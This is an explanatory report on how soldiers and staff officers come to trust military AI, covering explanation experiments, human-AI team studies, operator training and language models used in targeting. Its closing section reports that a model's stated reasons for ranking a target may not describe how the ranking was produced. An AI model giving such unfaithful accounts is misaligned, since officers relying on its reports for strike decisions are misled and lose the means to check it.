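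One study compared four combinations of two methods, marking the parts of a scene that influenced the software and showing what rewards it expected from each action, and found that no combination was clearly best. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* concluded that explanations have to be closely tailored to the situation, and that many agents that seemed excellent were too brittle to explain. If an agent fails because of an accident of its training, the interface cannot give a sensible reason for the failure. An accurate explanation would still reveal how brittle the agent was, but that would be more useful to an evaluator than to a soldier in the middle of a mission.

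DARPA's approach was typical of defence research. CSET's *Trusted Partners* observes that such research has focused more on building trust into systems, through features such as explainability, than on directly studying trust in human-machine teams.

### When an explanation persuades

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations helped, because people given a recommendation with an explanation did better than people working alone. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often, even an explanation they haven't read, will raise their score.

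To remove that advantage, Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an ordinary person. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. Explanations for the reviews highlighted the words or sentences that supported the recommendation, while those for the logic questions were short written arguments adapted from a textbook.

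People who saw the AI's recommendations with confidence scores but no explanations scored 89% on the beer reviews, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. They also beat both on the other two tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly improve results on any of the three tasks, and the score on the beer reviews was 88%.

The averages combine two effects that roughly cancelled out. On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its advice, good and bad. But on the book reviews, the explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious to most people, who learned from them to rely on it less.

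Highlighting evidence can persuade people to accept a wrong answer. If the AI wrongly calls a review positive and highlights its opening praise, a hurried reader may stop there and miss the disappointment at the end. The researchers tried highlighting the evidence for both answers, and then tried showing both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. The second method made people agree less with doubtful recommendations but didn't significantly improve their final accuracy, perhaps because it is easier to suspect an answer than to find a better one.

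A confidence score alone can have a similar effect. In another experiment on automated advice, people rejected more wrong advice when the system's confidence was low. But they also rejected more correct advice and took longer to decide, so the confidence information brought no net gain.

Review explanations written by a person instead of software did not significantly raise accuracy either, but participants liked them. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the human-written explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. An armed force that chose between the two designs based on soldiers' preferences would probably buy the one with explanations.

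The participants were online workers who were told the right answer after each item, and mistakes about beer reviews put no one's life at risk. It isn't obvious which way this biases the result, because soldiers have much stronger reasons to check but usually have less time and get far less feedback.

Some military research still assumes that explanations help. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) mathematically models a planner and an AI that together weigh a strike's expected harm to civilians against its military advantage. In the model, better explanations make both learn faster. The simulated team did well at first, but under high uncertainty trust collapsed faster than the rules could reduce the AI's authority. This is a useful warning about delays in oversight, but the simulation had no human participants, so it can't show whether a real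 planner would learn from the explanations or merely find them convincing.

### When people and AI do better together

The disappointing result on explanations looks fairly ordinary beside a larger body of experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis expresses differences in standard deviations so that scores from different tasks, such as those on medical images and bird photographs, can be averaged.

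People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.23. Whether that shortfall is a failure depends on the alternatives. If the law or the rules of engagement require a person to decide, using AI alone isn't an option, and the relevant figure is the improvement over the unaided person. The second figure then shows how much accuracy is lost by requiring a person to decide.

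The most important factor was which of the two was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from a single set of experiments, with the same interface and equally accurate AI, illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
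| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. If they are right, a unit that receives recognition software should maintain its soldiers' own skill at recognising vehicles, because the soldiers need it to catch the software's errors.

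Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to the results in this analysis, but they may still help in some cases, because the experiments varied so much that good and bad designs could have averaged out. Tasks that involved choosing among options, as target identification does, tended to show losses, while tasks that involved creating something may have shown gains. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance.

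In an October 2026 update that covers generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (by 0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, and a division of labour was associated with better results on both comparisons. Online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, which is some reason not to assume that soldiers would do as badly as Bansal's volunteers.

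The finding on explanations comes from comparing different experiments, and those that offered explanations may have differed in other ways. Explanations could also have produced a larger gain over people alone by making people defer to an AI that was better than they were. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also excludes simple classifiers, so it applies more to a staff officer using a chatbot than to a soldier using a recogniser.

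### Cheaper checks and first judgements

Defenders of explanations reply that most experiments tested the wrong kind. Highlighted words show what influenced the AI, but a reader still has to read the whole review to find out whether the AI is right. An explanation should help more if it makes the answer easier to check than to work out. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this with mazes. Explanations that made the AI's answer easier to verify reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made little difference on easy ones, because people could check those answers without help.

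For the soldier with the drone feed, a useful explanation of this kind might be an enlarged picture of the vehicle's roof with the words "no recognition panel found". The soldier can check the picture for a panel. A coloured patch over the engine might describe the software's calculation more faithfully, but the soldier can't compare it with anything. Some claims, however, can't be checked this easily. For example, the image won't show whether an enemy crew has captured the vehicle.

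Another approach is to ask for the person's judgement before showing the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others, in which people had to wait for the advice or request it, with 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Compared with showing the advice and an explanation from the start, the designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

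The military reason for asking soldiers to make a judgement before they see the software's answer is to keep their opinion independent of it. The earlier rule for settling disagreements with the software works only if the soldier has formed an opinion. Recording these first judgements would also show how accurate soldiers are without the software, which commanders often don't know.

The main drawback of independent judgement is the time it takes. If each judgement takes 20 seconds, judging all 1,000 objects from the rare-target example would take about five and a half hours. Judging only the 67 flagged objects would take 22 minutes, but the soldier would know from being asked that the software had flagged them, so the judgement would no longer be independent. Mixing in an equal number of unflagged objects would hide which ones were flagged and bring the total to about 45 minutes. A Patriot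 crew with ten seconds could not do any of this, so the independent judgement has to go into the design and the rules beforehand.

The value of independent judgements also depends on the people who make them. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports a 2025 experiment on detecting undersea threats. Participants used the automatic cues sensibly, and fatigue did not change how they used them. But when participants were alert, the cues did not improve their detection or classification of targets, and as they tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. A system that asked sailors for a first judgement and their confidence in it might therefore collect confident errors late in a night watch.

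### Which information helped with which task

When an aid could not identify a target, the information that most helped people decide whether to shoot was how often such targets were hostile, shown beside the target. In searches for mines or camouflaged soldiers, giving people a general reason for the aid's errors raised their trust whether or not that trust was justified, while telling them that its false alarm rate had changed kept their own judgement steadier. On short texts with two possible answers, a calibrated confidence score helped as much as a confidence score combined with an explanation. Explanations helped most on mazes, where people could check an answer faster than they could find one.

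The soldier's label combines two tasks, identifying the object as a vehicle and judging whether it is hostile. For the identification, the software need only show a calibrated score and perhaps an enlarged picture, because the soldier can check by looking. Whether the vehicle is hostile depends on how many hostile vehicles are in the area and where the friendly ones are, so a map of the overdue convoy's route may help most.

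## Training operators to know what the system can and cannot do

The soldier with the drone feed has to learn beforehand whatever the display leaves out. A course can teach procedures, such as starting the software, changing its alarm threshold and reporting a labelled vehicle in the right format. It can also teach the soldier to predict how the software will behave, such as whether it will find a truck under netting or misidentify a tractor. A soldier could pass every test of procedure and still be unable to make these predictions.

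The Army Research Laboratory team that studied the Patriot shootdowns centered its advice on the difference between performing drilled tasks and fighting an air battle. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) wrote in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that a trainee could meet each task standard in turn and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. Drills suit jobs with a fixed order of steps, such as setting up a launcher. In an air battle, the next step depends on what the operator has just noticed, and several sequences may lead to the same good result.

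Drills still matter, because a crew with ten seconds to act has no time to look for a control, and Hawley and colleagues wanted crews to master the routine work first. But if a course teaches only drills, trainees will build a mental model of the system from whatever they happen to see, and it may be wrong.

### Advice to the Army, and what came of it

In 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that Patriot crews train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises." Hawley and colleagues agreed, but thought the Army could follow this advice and gain little. If instructors add a false missile track like the one in 2003 to an exercise, crews will learn to recognise that track, but the next fault will be different. Trainees also start to recognise a scenario after about three uses and respond to what they remember will happen. The team therefore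 wanted many varied problems in which crews had to question the system's recommendation, were allowed to make mistakes, and then heard from an expert why each decision was good or bad.

Operating Patriot itself may be a poor way to learn what the system can and cannot do. When it handles most tasks automatically, beginners make few judgements and so improve little at making them. Hawley and colleagues asked whether trainees should start on a less automated version, but left the question to future research.

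They also thought the Army qualified its operators much too quickly:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Army Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Army Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The Israeli figure includes general officer training and a period as a junior operator, and the American figures are estimates from conversations with experts. The team also did not show that Israeli crews misidentified fewer aircraft. Still, more than half of the American enlisted operators' 19-week course covered maintenance, which left little time for learning when to doubt a track.

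The first chance to apply the advice came between autumn 2005 and summer 2006, when a unit trained for the test of Patriot's corrected software. Hawley and Mares (2007) report in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that the unit was completing its training events without meeting its performance objectives.

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators and had them rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9, while automation bias averaged only 3.0. Most of the soldiers said the Army had stressed the danger of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply go along with the system when deciding whether to fire.

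Training in how the system behaves had not kept up with the warnings. It was still mainly procedural, and soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew, often on deployment, when they had time with the equipment. Drzymala and colleagues think that not knowing how the system behaves can itself produce automation bias, because operators must notice that something looks odd before they can challenge the system. Their seven recommendations include teaching why the system does things, what its limits are, and how changing one setting affects everything downstream. Hawley's team had asked for much of this 13 years earlier.

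The rankings are opinions from a small group, and an operator who over-relies on Patriot without realising it would also rank automation bias near the bottom. The experienced warrant officers took automation bias more seriously than other soldiers did. The 15 operators averaged 2.9 years of Patriot experience, but that doesn't show how long the Army now trains people before certifying them.

### Practice with failures

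The simplest way to teach operators that a system can fail is to let it fail in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some received a few wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that the aid could be wrong. The researchers measured how much of the relevant information each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

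People who had seen the aid fail checked significantly more, but some of them still followed it when it later gave a false diagnosis. The study was probably too small to show whether the training made this less likely. If each group had 12 people and practice cut the share who followed a wrong diagnosis from 40% to 20%, we would expect about two people to follow it instead of five, a difference that chance could easily produce.

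Instructors also have to decide how many failures to include. Suppose, as before, that the recogniser is wrong about 5% of vehicles in open ground, and an instructor wants the soldier to see ten of those errors. At that rate, the soldier would have to view about 200 vehicles. An instructor with one hour will probably show 20 vehicles and choose ones the recogniser gets wrong for half of them. The soldier will learn what the errors look like, but may also conclude that the software is wrong half the time and stop using it. The instructor could follow this lesson with a session at the realistic error rate, so that the soldier learns how rare errors are.

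Realistic practice also has a drawback, since long runs of correct output encourage people to stop checking. Hawley and colleagues cite work from 2002 that found people examined the underlying information less carefully when automation offered them a decision than when it didn't. They also cite a 2005 finding that people can manage imperfect automation if somebody warns them about the nature and source of its faults, but that automation less than 75% reliable is worse than none. That threshold can't hold for every task, because it depends on how accurate people are without automation.

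### Teaching the conditions for trust

Soldiers who know only that a system sometimes fails have to check everything or guess. In work on Army aviators in the late 1990s, Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman proposed training operators in "situation-specific trust". Operators learn in which conditions the aid does well and in which its advice is suspect, and rely on it accordingly. For the soldier with the drone feed, the lesson might be to accept the software's labels in open ground, check them at the tree line and ignore them under the trees.

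Training therefore depends on testing. Testers have to push the system past the point where it performs well, find out why it fails there, and tell the instructors, a step the Army missed with Patriot before 2003. Hawley and colleagues doubted that even well-prepared operators with good information would always manage the judgements this kind of trust requires, and they called for much more research.

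Mozannar and colleagues (2023) automated part of the work in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their method starts with a person's likely default, such as always accepting the AI's answer, and searches labelled examples for groups of similar cases in which that default does badly. A language model then describes each group by comparing it with cases outside the group. The person practises on examples from each group, gets feedback and sees the description.

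They tried this on two tasks. The lessons raised accuracy by about 5% when people looked for traffic lights in blurred images, without slowing them down. The lessons helped much less when people answered multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT's help, possibly because its explanations already gave clues about when to doubt it. Another group, which received only advice during the task on when to rely on the AI, did worse and took longer. A printed card that reads "unreliable in forest" may therefore be a poor substitute for an hour of practice, although one experiment on traffic lights can't establish that for soldiers.

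The method also needs labelled examples from where people will use the system. A unit arriving in a new theatre has none, so its lessons will cover groups from somewhere else.

### General knowledge of AI

Courses on particular systems are expensive, so armed forces may hope that a general education in AI can partly replace them. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the largest relevant experiment. In it, 9,000 respondents in nine countries were asked to identify aircraft, and could change their answer after seeing advice attributed to an AI or to a human analyst.

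Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge and experience tended to rely on it too much. This tendency levelled off among those with the most knowledge and experience. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

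The experiment compared different people at one moment and didn't train anyone, so nobody knows whether a course would move a person along the curve. Those with extensive AI experience probably differ from the rest in education and occupation too. If training does move people along the curve, a few hours of instruction might turn a sceptic into someone who accepts too much.

The result also may not apply directly to soldiers. The respondents were members of the public answering a survey, with no crew to consult, no experience of real radar tracks and no aircrew at risk. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with a similar sample of the public. The cadets had better calibrated views of AI and were less prone to automation bias.

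The paper suggests that military training in decision-making can reduce that bias. But the academy selects its cadets, so part of the difference may have existed before they arrived, and results from cadets may not hold for officers on duty. The paper's finding that reducing over-reliance does not automatically reduce unjustified aversion is more useful to course designers. A course made up entirely of stories about AI failures could correct over-reliance but leave aversion unchanged or make it worse.

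### When an update makes a lesson wrong

What a soldier learns about where a system fails may no longer be true after an update. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues used the same kind of simulated assembly line as in their work on error boundaries, and partway through replaced the AI with a more accurate one. The joint performance of person and AI fell if the new version made errors in cases where people had learned to rely on the old one, but improved if the update only removed errors.

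They measure the compatibility of an update as

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

so a score of 100% means that the update introduced no new errors.

In the hypothetical example, the old recogniser was right about 665 of 700 vehicles in the open and 180 of 300 in forest. A soldier who relied on it only in the open, and was right about 240 of the forest vehicles unaided, reached 90.5%. Suppose an update raises the software's forest figure to 255 but lowers its open figure to 625. The software's own accuracy rises from 84.5% to 88%, and its compatibility could be as high as 95%, but a soldier who keeps the old habit now reaches only 86.5%. Retraining the soldier to rely on the software everywhere raises the result only to 88%, so the unit would have done better to keep the old version, when the soldier's skill in forest still added to the software's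 accuracy in the open.

Developers can reduce this problem by penalising new errors when they retrain a system, though this usually makes the system less accurate. They may have good reasons to accept an incompatible update, for instance if the enemy has learned to exploit the old errors.

Training that was correct before an update can also lead to disuse after it. Suppose a helicopter's threat-warning system often mistakes burning oil wells for missile launches, and instructors teach crews to discount alerts near them. Once an update fixes the fault, an alert near a burning well probably means a missile, but crews with the old training will discount it, and the alert sounds the same as it did before the update.

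To prevent this, somebody has to tell operators which conditions have changed, not just that accuracy has "improved". Armed forces will find it hard to keep up. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, published by the US military's news service, DVIDS, acknowledges that the Army has traditionally taken years to write doctrine, so a lesson about one software version could be obsolete before it reached the manual.

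### Keeping the skill to check

Soldiers who rely on software practise less. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein's warning that "smart" technology can disable experts by filtering out the information they use, and stop beginners from becoming experts. New operators may never learn to search a scene for themselves.

Skill loss would undo much of the benefit of the earlier lessons. If the soldier's unaided accuracy in forest fell from 80% to 60%, relying on the original software only in the open would give an overall accuracy of 84.5% instead of 90.5%, which is no better than always accepting the label.

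*What Must a Soldier Still Know?* (Reid, September 2026) proposes that the Army draw a "competence line" separating tasks for machines, tasks that people and machines share, and skills that soldiers must still be able to use without machine help. Commanders would then train and assess soldiers accordingly. The hard part is choosing the third group, because each skill in it takes training time from others.

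New equipment and basic skills both compete for training hours. In October 2026, Stassis, in *US soldiers must train on ‘new basics’ of unmanned systems, officials say*, reported officials' calls for more training with drones and other unmanned equipment. That December, Sampson, in *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy*, reported a renewed emphasis on basic skills for battlefields where GPS and radio may not work.

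Operators need different exercises for AI that stops working and AI that keeps running but is wrong. Map reading prepares soldiers for a system that has stopped, which they usually notice. But a soldier who navigates well by compass with the GPS switched off may still follow a GPS receiver that an enemy has fed a false position. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Army research psychologist Michael Hay asks leaders to prepare units for AI that is unavailable, manipulated or simply incorrect.

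Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and they talked less before acting. Training individuals to be sceptical may not help much if the automation also leads them to consult each other less, so crews need to practise questioning its cues together.

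The evidence that AI erodes soldiers' skills is more limited than the debate suggests. Hay relies partly on preliminary studies of education and thinking, and says civilian findings may not apply to exhausted soldiers in danger. He wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres that vary sleep, stress and how AI presents its answers. Until someone runs these experiments, Reid's line will have to rest mostly on commanders' judgement.

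### Training people as handlers

Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that soldiers should work with opaque AI systems as handlers work with military dogs, a more radical proposal that would change when training starts. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasoning but has watched it learn, knows what distracts it and can often sense when it is about to misbehave. The handler also decides when to let it off the leash and is responsible for the result.

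For software, this means soldiers would start working with the system while developers were still training it. They would see its data, watch its mistakes and try to trick or break it. After a mission, they would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in retraining. Wood thinks this familiarity would produce reliable "gut feelings", which matter when there is no time to study an explanation.

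The proposal fits what is known about boundary awareness, because a soldier who has spent a week trying to fool the recogniser will know far more about its limits than one who has watched a demonstration. But Wood calls the proposal a sketch and reports no trial in which handlers outperformed ordinary users.

Wood himself raises some difficulties with the comparison to dogs. One faulty AI may run on many networked machines, so its mistakes can spread in a way that a dog's cannot. Its errors can come from bad or poisoned data instead of fear, so a handler must watch for different signs. Soldiers may also become too attached to a machine. Wood cites one who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot, even though the robot was meant to keep him out of danger. Wood suggests pairing handlers with the program and treating the vehicle that carries it as expendable.

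The comparison with dog handlers also has more basic problems. A handler can see when a dog is nervous, but a classifier's wrong labels look just like its right ones, so it isn't clear what an operator's gut feeling about it would respond to. An update can also replace the system the operator knew, whereas a dog stays the same dog from one day to the next. And one classifier may have thousands of users, most of whom could never be present while it is trained.

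Wood wants handlers to see the AI as a collaborator, but this could encourage them to expect human-like behaviour and so misjudge it. Giving handlers responsibility is fair if they have the knowledge, authority and time to stop a mistake. Otherwise, an armed force could use the title of handler to blame an operator for a weakness that no one had found, much as the Patriot board blamed the tactical director based on what it learned afterwards.

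### What armed forces now require and teach

Official requirements are broad. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation. Wood points out that the directive does not explore how they are to gain that understanding. British defence policy of 2022 requires the people concerned to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. Neither requirement specifies how well an operator must be able to predict a system's behaviour before using it.

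The US Army's publicised courses mostly teach people to use language models. The Command and General Staff College, which educates mid-career officers, added a 48-hour elective on AI that 130 students took in 2026. Nearly two-thirds of them had little or no experience of AI in operations, according to DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman*. The instructors, who compare AI to a rifle, first explain how a model is built and trained, and then have students build AI agents for their next units.

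Students who build an agent should see some of its failures, which is a small step towards becoming the kind of handler Wood describes. The comparison with a rifle is less helpful, because a soldier knows at once when a rifle jams but may send a language model's wrong answer up the chain of command without noticing. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve does describe the effect of learning, newcomers to AI who take a short course are the people most at risk of finishing it overconfident.

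The Army's doctrine writers take a different approach, in which everyone gets basic instruction and each division is to have one "master gunner" with much deeper knowledge. Their director compares it to teaching every soldier first aid while assigning a medic to each platoon. A combat unit could do the same for its recognition software, and the expert would be an obvious person to send to the developers and to explain each update. However, the expert would not be with the soldier when the software displays a label.

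A proposal in Small Wars Journal would use office work as practice in questioning AI recommendations. Teaching staff would question an AI's recommended grades hundreds of times in the classroom before commanders have to question an AI's targeting recommendation under fire. The repetitions would cost little, and mistakes would not kill anyone. But good teachers can disagree about an essay, so staff may not find out whether they were right to overrule the AI. The habit of reading essays closely also may not transfer to examining a blurred image of a truck.

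## Language models and targeting software in military staffs

By the time a target reaches a staff officer in a headquarters, software has combined the original detection with other intelligence, ranked the target against hundreds of alternatives and perhaps written a paragraph in its favour. The officer rarely sees the output of the recognition software, such as a box drawn around a vehicle, and has to decide whether to rely on the final result without having seen the steps that followed.

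### What staffs use

The best-known software of this kind in US headquarters is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes how it combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. Anthropic's language model Claude runs inside Maven, where it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

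Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the software in a March 2026 video. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the software identified possible targets and moved them into a "workflow" for commanders to consider. Stanley said that people used to do this in eight or nine systems, moving detections around by hand. That was slow, but it gave them a chance to notice entries that looked odd.

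Military staffs also use language models for more ordinary work, such as the country analysis that Marine planners used in war games. The Pentagon is in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of the company's technology. If the Pentagon replaces Anthropic's model, Claude, with another company's, what staff officers have learned about Claude's mistakes may not apply to the new model.

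Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of others, is assigning work to AI agents. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the arrangement at an Army conference in October 2026. According to Ceder's Military Times report on the speech, the command gives each agent the same work role as a human and trains it for that role as it would a person. Teams of agents check in with a human team every day. A governance board decides whether an agent may continue a task unsupervised. Eubank said that all the work is "human-in-the-loop" for now.

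Deciding this for each task follows Lee and See's idea of specificity, since an agent may be good at one task and bad at the next. The daily check-in is harder to interpret. The agents are at step five of Sheridan's scale if people approve each action between check-ins, but if people only review the day's work afterwards, the agents have already acted. Giving an agent a human's job title may also lead staff to expect it to do everything else a person in that job could.

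Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 130 working days, so even if checking the work takes only a twentieth as long as doing it did, a reviewer needs more than six days to check what the agent produces in two. Unless the command adds reviewers, its reviewers will end up checking only a sample.

### From a database record to an approval

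Consider a hypothetical building beside a harbour. An intelligence database lists it as a naval store, but a clinic moved in three years ago. In a simplified version of the process, the record might reach an approving officer like this:

| Step | What the officer sees | What the officer may not see |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst enters the building in the database | A category and coordinates | When anyone last checked, and notes in other systems |
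| Software combines the record with other intelligence | A map with several sources marked on it | Whether those sources are independent or repeat the same record |
| A language model ranks the target | A position on a list and some reasons | Whether the reasons had anything to do with the position |
| The model drafts a legal justification | A clear argument for striking a naval store | That the argument takes "naval store" for granted |
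| The officer approves or rejects the strike | All of the above, and the time left | Buildings the software ranked too low to display |

The error is in the first row, and every later step makes the recommendation look better supported without testing it. The legal argument might be faultless, because a naval store is a lawful target, so an officer who carefully checks its reasoning will find no errors.

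Better recognition software wouldn't help much here either, because a building whose type and coordinates are already in a database doesn't need to be recognised. Military Times cites Defense Department data that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, and that accuracy matters a great deal when the object is a truck under trees.

Volume makes such errors hard to catch. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One officer approving 1,000 targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each, and 20 officers working round the clock would have just under half an hour. Staffs prepare many targets long before a war, so they may have had much longer to review them, but records prepared early can also go out of date. If 1% of the records behind 1,000 targets are wrong, ten strikes will hit the wrong thing. The officers will see about 99 sound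 recommendations for each bad one, which makes it hard to stay vigilant.

### Generalising from one answer to another

People who write clearly about a subject usually know something about it, so readers reasonably take fluency as a sign of competence. That sign is less reliable with a language model, which, unlike a database, writes fluently about almost anything, including subjects on which it is often wrong.

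People also tend to assume that anyone who can do a hard task can do an easier one of the same kind. An officer who sees a model summarise a 200-page estimate of an enemy's logistics will probably trust it to count the bridges mentioned in the document. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how this assumption can make a more capable model do worse in use. In their hypothetical example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Given 100 questions of each type, a user who realises that the weaker model can do only arithmetic gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers. A user who decides that the stronger model is good at mathematics gives it all 300 questions and gets 100 wrong answers.

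Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise from a language model's answers. They asked online participants how likely a model was to answer a particular question correctly, then showed each participant how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. This is often sensible, since a right answer about a television comedy implies nothing about arithmetic. A small language model called BERT could predict fairly well from the text of the questions when people would change their estimates. It predicted that they would do so 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

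Some of these revisions were natural but mistaken. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics problem about saving and spending became more confident that the model could solve a one-line arithmetic problem, but Llama-2, a model from Meta, solved the economics problem and got the arithmetic wrong. It also solved one puzzle about footballers swapping positions, then failed a nearly identical one.

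The researchers used BERT's predictions to estimate how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4, the most capable model, matched best. They then increased the penalty for mistakes until a person should use a model only if it was at least 99% likely to be right. By the threshold rule *L* / (*G* + *L*), this standard applies when a wrong answer loses 99 times what a right one gains. Under it, GPT-4 matched worst, behind far smaller models.

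This is a reason for caution in a targeting staff, where mistakes can have very serious consequences, but not a reason to buy a weaker model. Scores at the 99% threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%. The participants never had to use a model for anything important. All eight models are now old, and people may have since learned more about what such models can do.

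### What readers can tell from the text

An officer who can't predict where a model will fail might still be able to spot a bad answer by reading it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In the study, 301 people in the United States read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which chatbot users don't normally see.

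The main measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, but the readers' confidence scored only 59% to 60%. The text therefore gave readers little of the information inside the model that would have helped them.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In one version of the experiment, readers saw only a short sentence stating how sure the model was, and they did about as well as those who read full explanations (57% against 54%, a difference that could easily be chance). A headquarters that asks its software for fuller justifications may therefore make its officers feel better informed when they are not.

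On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The study's design probably exaggerated this, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which a model's confidence was low. The three models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions used, so even a reader with a fair idea of a model's usual accuracy would have seemed to overestimate it. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

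When the model's wording matched its internal confidence, so that it wrote "I am not sure" about low-confidence answers, readers' estimates followed its accuracy more closely. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match. The matched wording didn't help readers choose better answers themselves, because most of them didn't know the subject. On the multiple-choice questions generally, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Unlike these readers, staff officers can ask an analyst, and a well-placed "not sure" would show them when to do it.

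Newer research suggests that a model's confidence is still an imperfect guide to whether its answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that on realistic factual questions a model's confidence favours the right answer about 70% to 85% of the time. In the paper's example, a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. It would then answer fewer than 40 of every 100 questions, and many staff officers would soon stop using it.

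The studies in that review date from 2024 and 2025, so they don't cover 2026 models. Current models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but the remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier for readers to spot, and rarer errors in fluent text could even be harder to catch. Comparable tests of readers with 2026 models would settle this, but they seem to be scarce.

### Stated reasons

An officer may ask a model why it ranked a building so high. The model generates its answer the same way it generates any other text, and the answer may not describe the calculation that produced the ranking.

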